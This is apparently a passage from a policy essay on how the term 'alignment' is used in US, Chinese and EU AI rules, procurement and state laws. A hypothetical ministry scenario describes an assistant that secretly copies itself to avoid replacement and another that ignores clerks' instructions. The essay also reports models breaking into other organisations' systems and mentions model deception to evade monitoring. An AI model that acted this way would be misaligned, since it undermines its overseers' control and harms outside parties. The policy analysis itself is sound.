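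One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. According to the order, this happened because the model's training put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order also calls diversity policies "an existential threat to reliable AI", whereas the threat in "existential safety" is human extinction.

The White House budget office (OMB) introduced the word "alignment" when it told agencies how to carry out the order. A footnote in its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) recommends that agencies check the "alignment" of free, open-source models with the two principles. The word may simply mean "agreement" here. But OMB also lets agencies ask vendors about their post-training and request scores on bias, helpfulness and honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic had used similar evidence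 to argue that their assistants were aligned with users or with human values, and a vendor can now use it to argue that a model is politically neutral.

Truthfulness and neutrality can be hard to apply together. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, a truthful model will answer no. Agencies must give their staff a way to report violations, so an employee who considers that answer partisan could report it. Someone would then have to decide whether the answer was biased or just accurate, so requiring neutrality doesn't settle whose judgment the model should follow.

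Under the order, a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and must then pay for shutting the model down. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was applying the principles to its own purchases. The order does not extend them to the private market, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work there.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the general public, not just to those the government buys, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A company that trains a chatbot to uphold these state-chosen values could call the work "value alignment", the term Wang Huanchao criticized.

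### "The model has been aligned"

Suppose a pensions ministry is choosing among three assistants for answering letters, and each vendor's brochure promises that "the model has been aligned".

- The first assistant writes good, even-handed letters, but when the ministry plans to replace it, it secretly copies itself to another server.
- The second does whatever its developer intends, which includes praising one political party, and staff can switch it off at any time.
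- The third is just as easy to switch off and has no political slant, but it often ignores the clerks' instructions.

The table shows whether the brochure's claim would be true under each meaning.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Copies itself | Praises a party | Ignores instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can control it | False | True | True |
| It does what its user or developer intends | False, since nobody wanted the copy | True for the developer | False |
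| Its answers are politically neutral | True | False | True |
| It has gone through alignment training | True | True | True |

The third assistant counts as controllable only because it is too weak to do much harm before someone switches it off. The claim in the last row, which follows the wording of Annex XI, is the easiest for a vendor to prove and the least useful to the ministry. A minister worried about losing control and a minister worried about political bias could both accept the brochure's sentence and still buy an assistant with the fault they feared.

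### Laws that name events

The main definitions in the two best-known American state laws on advanced AI describe events, not alignment. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law treats a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

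New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act in December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

Under definitions like these, a state doesn't have to prove that a model was misaligned, and a developer can't avoid reporting a death by arguing that its model was aligned. The ambiguity of "alignment" therefore does less harm in law. Similarly, in the EU code, Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and treat misalignment as only one possible cause. A company following the code has to assess that risk whatever it calls its training.

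A legal definition based on specific events can miss a model that behaves badly without causing any of them. Anthropic judged its models misaligned after they broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably not cover the break-ins, because nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found that the models had not hidden what they were doing. The EU code is more sensitive to such warnings, because it calls for companies to reassess their safety plans if a serious incident or a near miss suggests that the risks from their models are no longer acceptable.

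Ambiguity can do more damage in government purchasing. An agency that asks for a model's "alignment" with political principles might mistake evidence of neutrality for evidence of control. OMB reduces that risk by naming the two principles and listing the evidence agencies can request, but a contract clause that only required an "aligned" model would leave the agency in the same position as the pensions ministry.

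### What companies tell governments

Post-training comes up when companies try to reassure lawmakers. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any widely used model of similar ability. He then called government regulation critical for reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He offered the results of post-training as evidence about a current product, not as proof that the larger problem was under control. One hearing can't show whether companies usually make this distinction.

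Companies that support the Alignment Project would also find it hard to tell the UK government that alignment is solved or that their chatbot training is enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back the fund, whose website describes today's methods as probably inadequate. In the government's press release, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said it was urgent to better understand how increasingly intelligent AI systems work. Sponsorship is good publicity, though, so it is weak evidence of a company's motives.

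Before releasing a model, a company that follows the EU code sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company can cite post-training as evidence, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, which Samwald and colleagues list as an example of a safety measure. But it must also describe the training's limitations and show that the protection is robust enough against jailbreaks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, so they can see what it does without most of that training.
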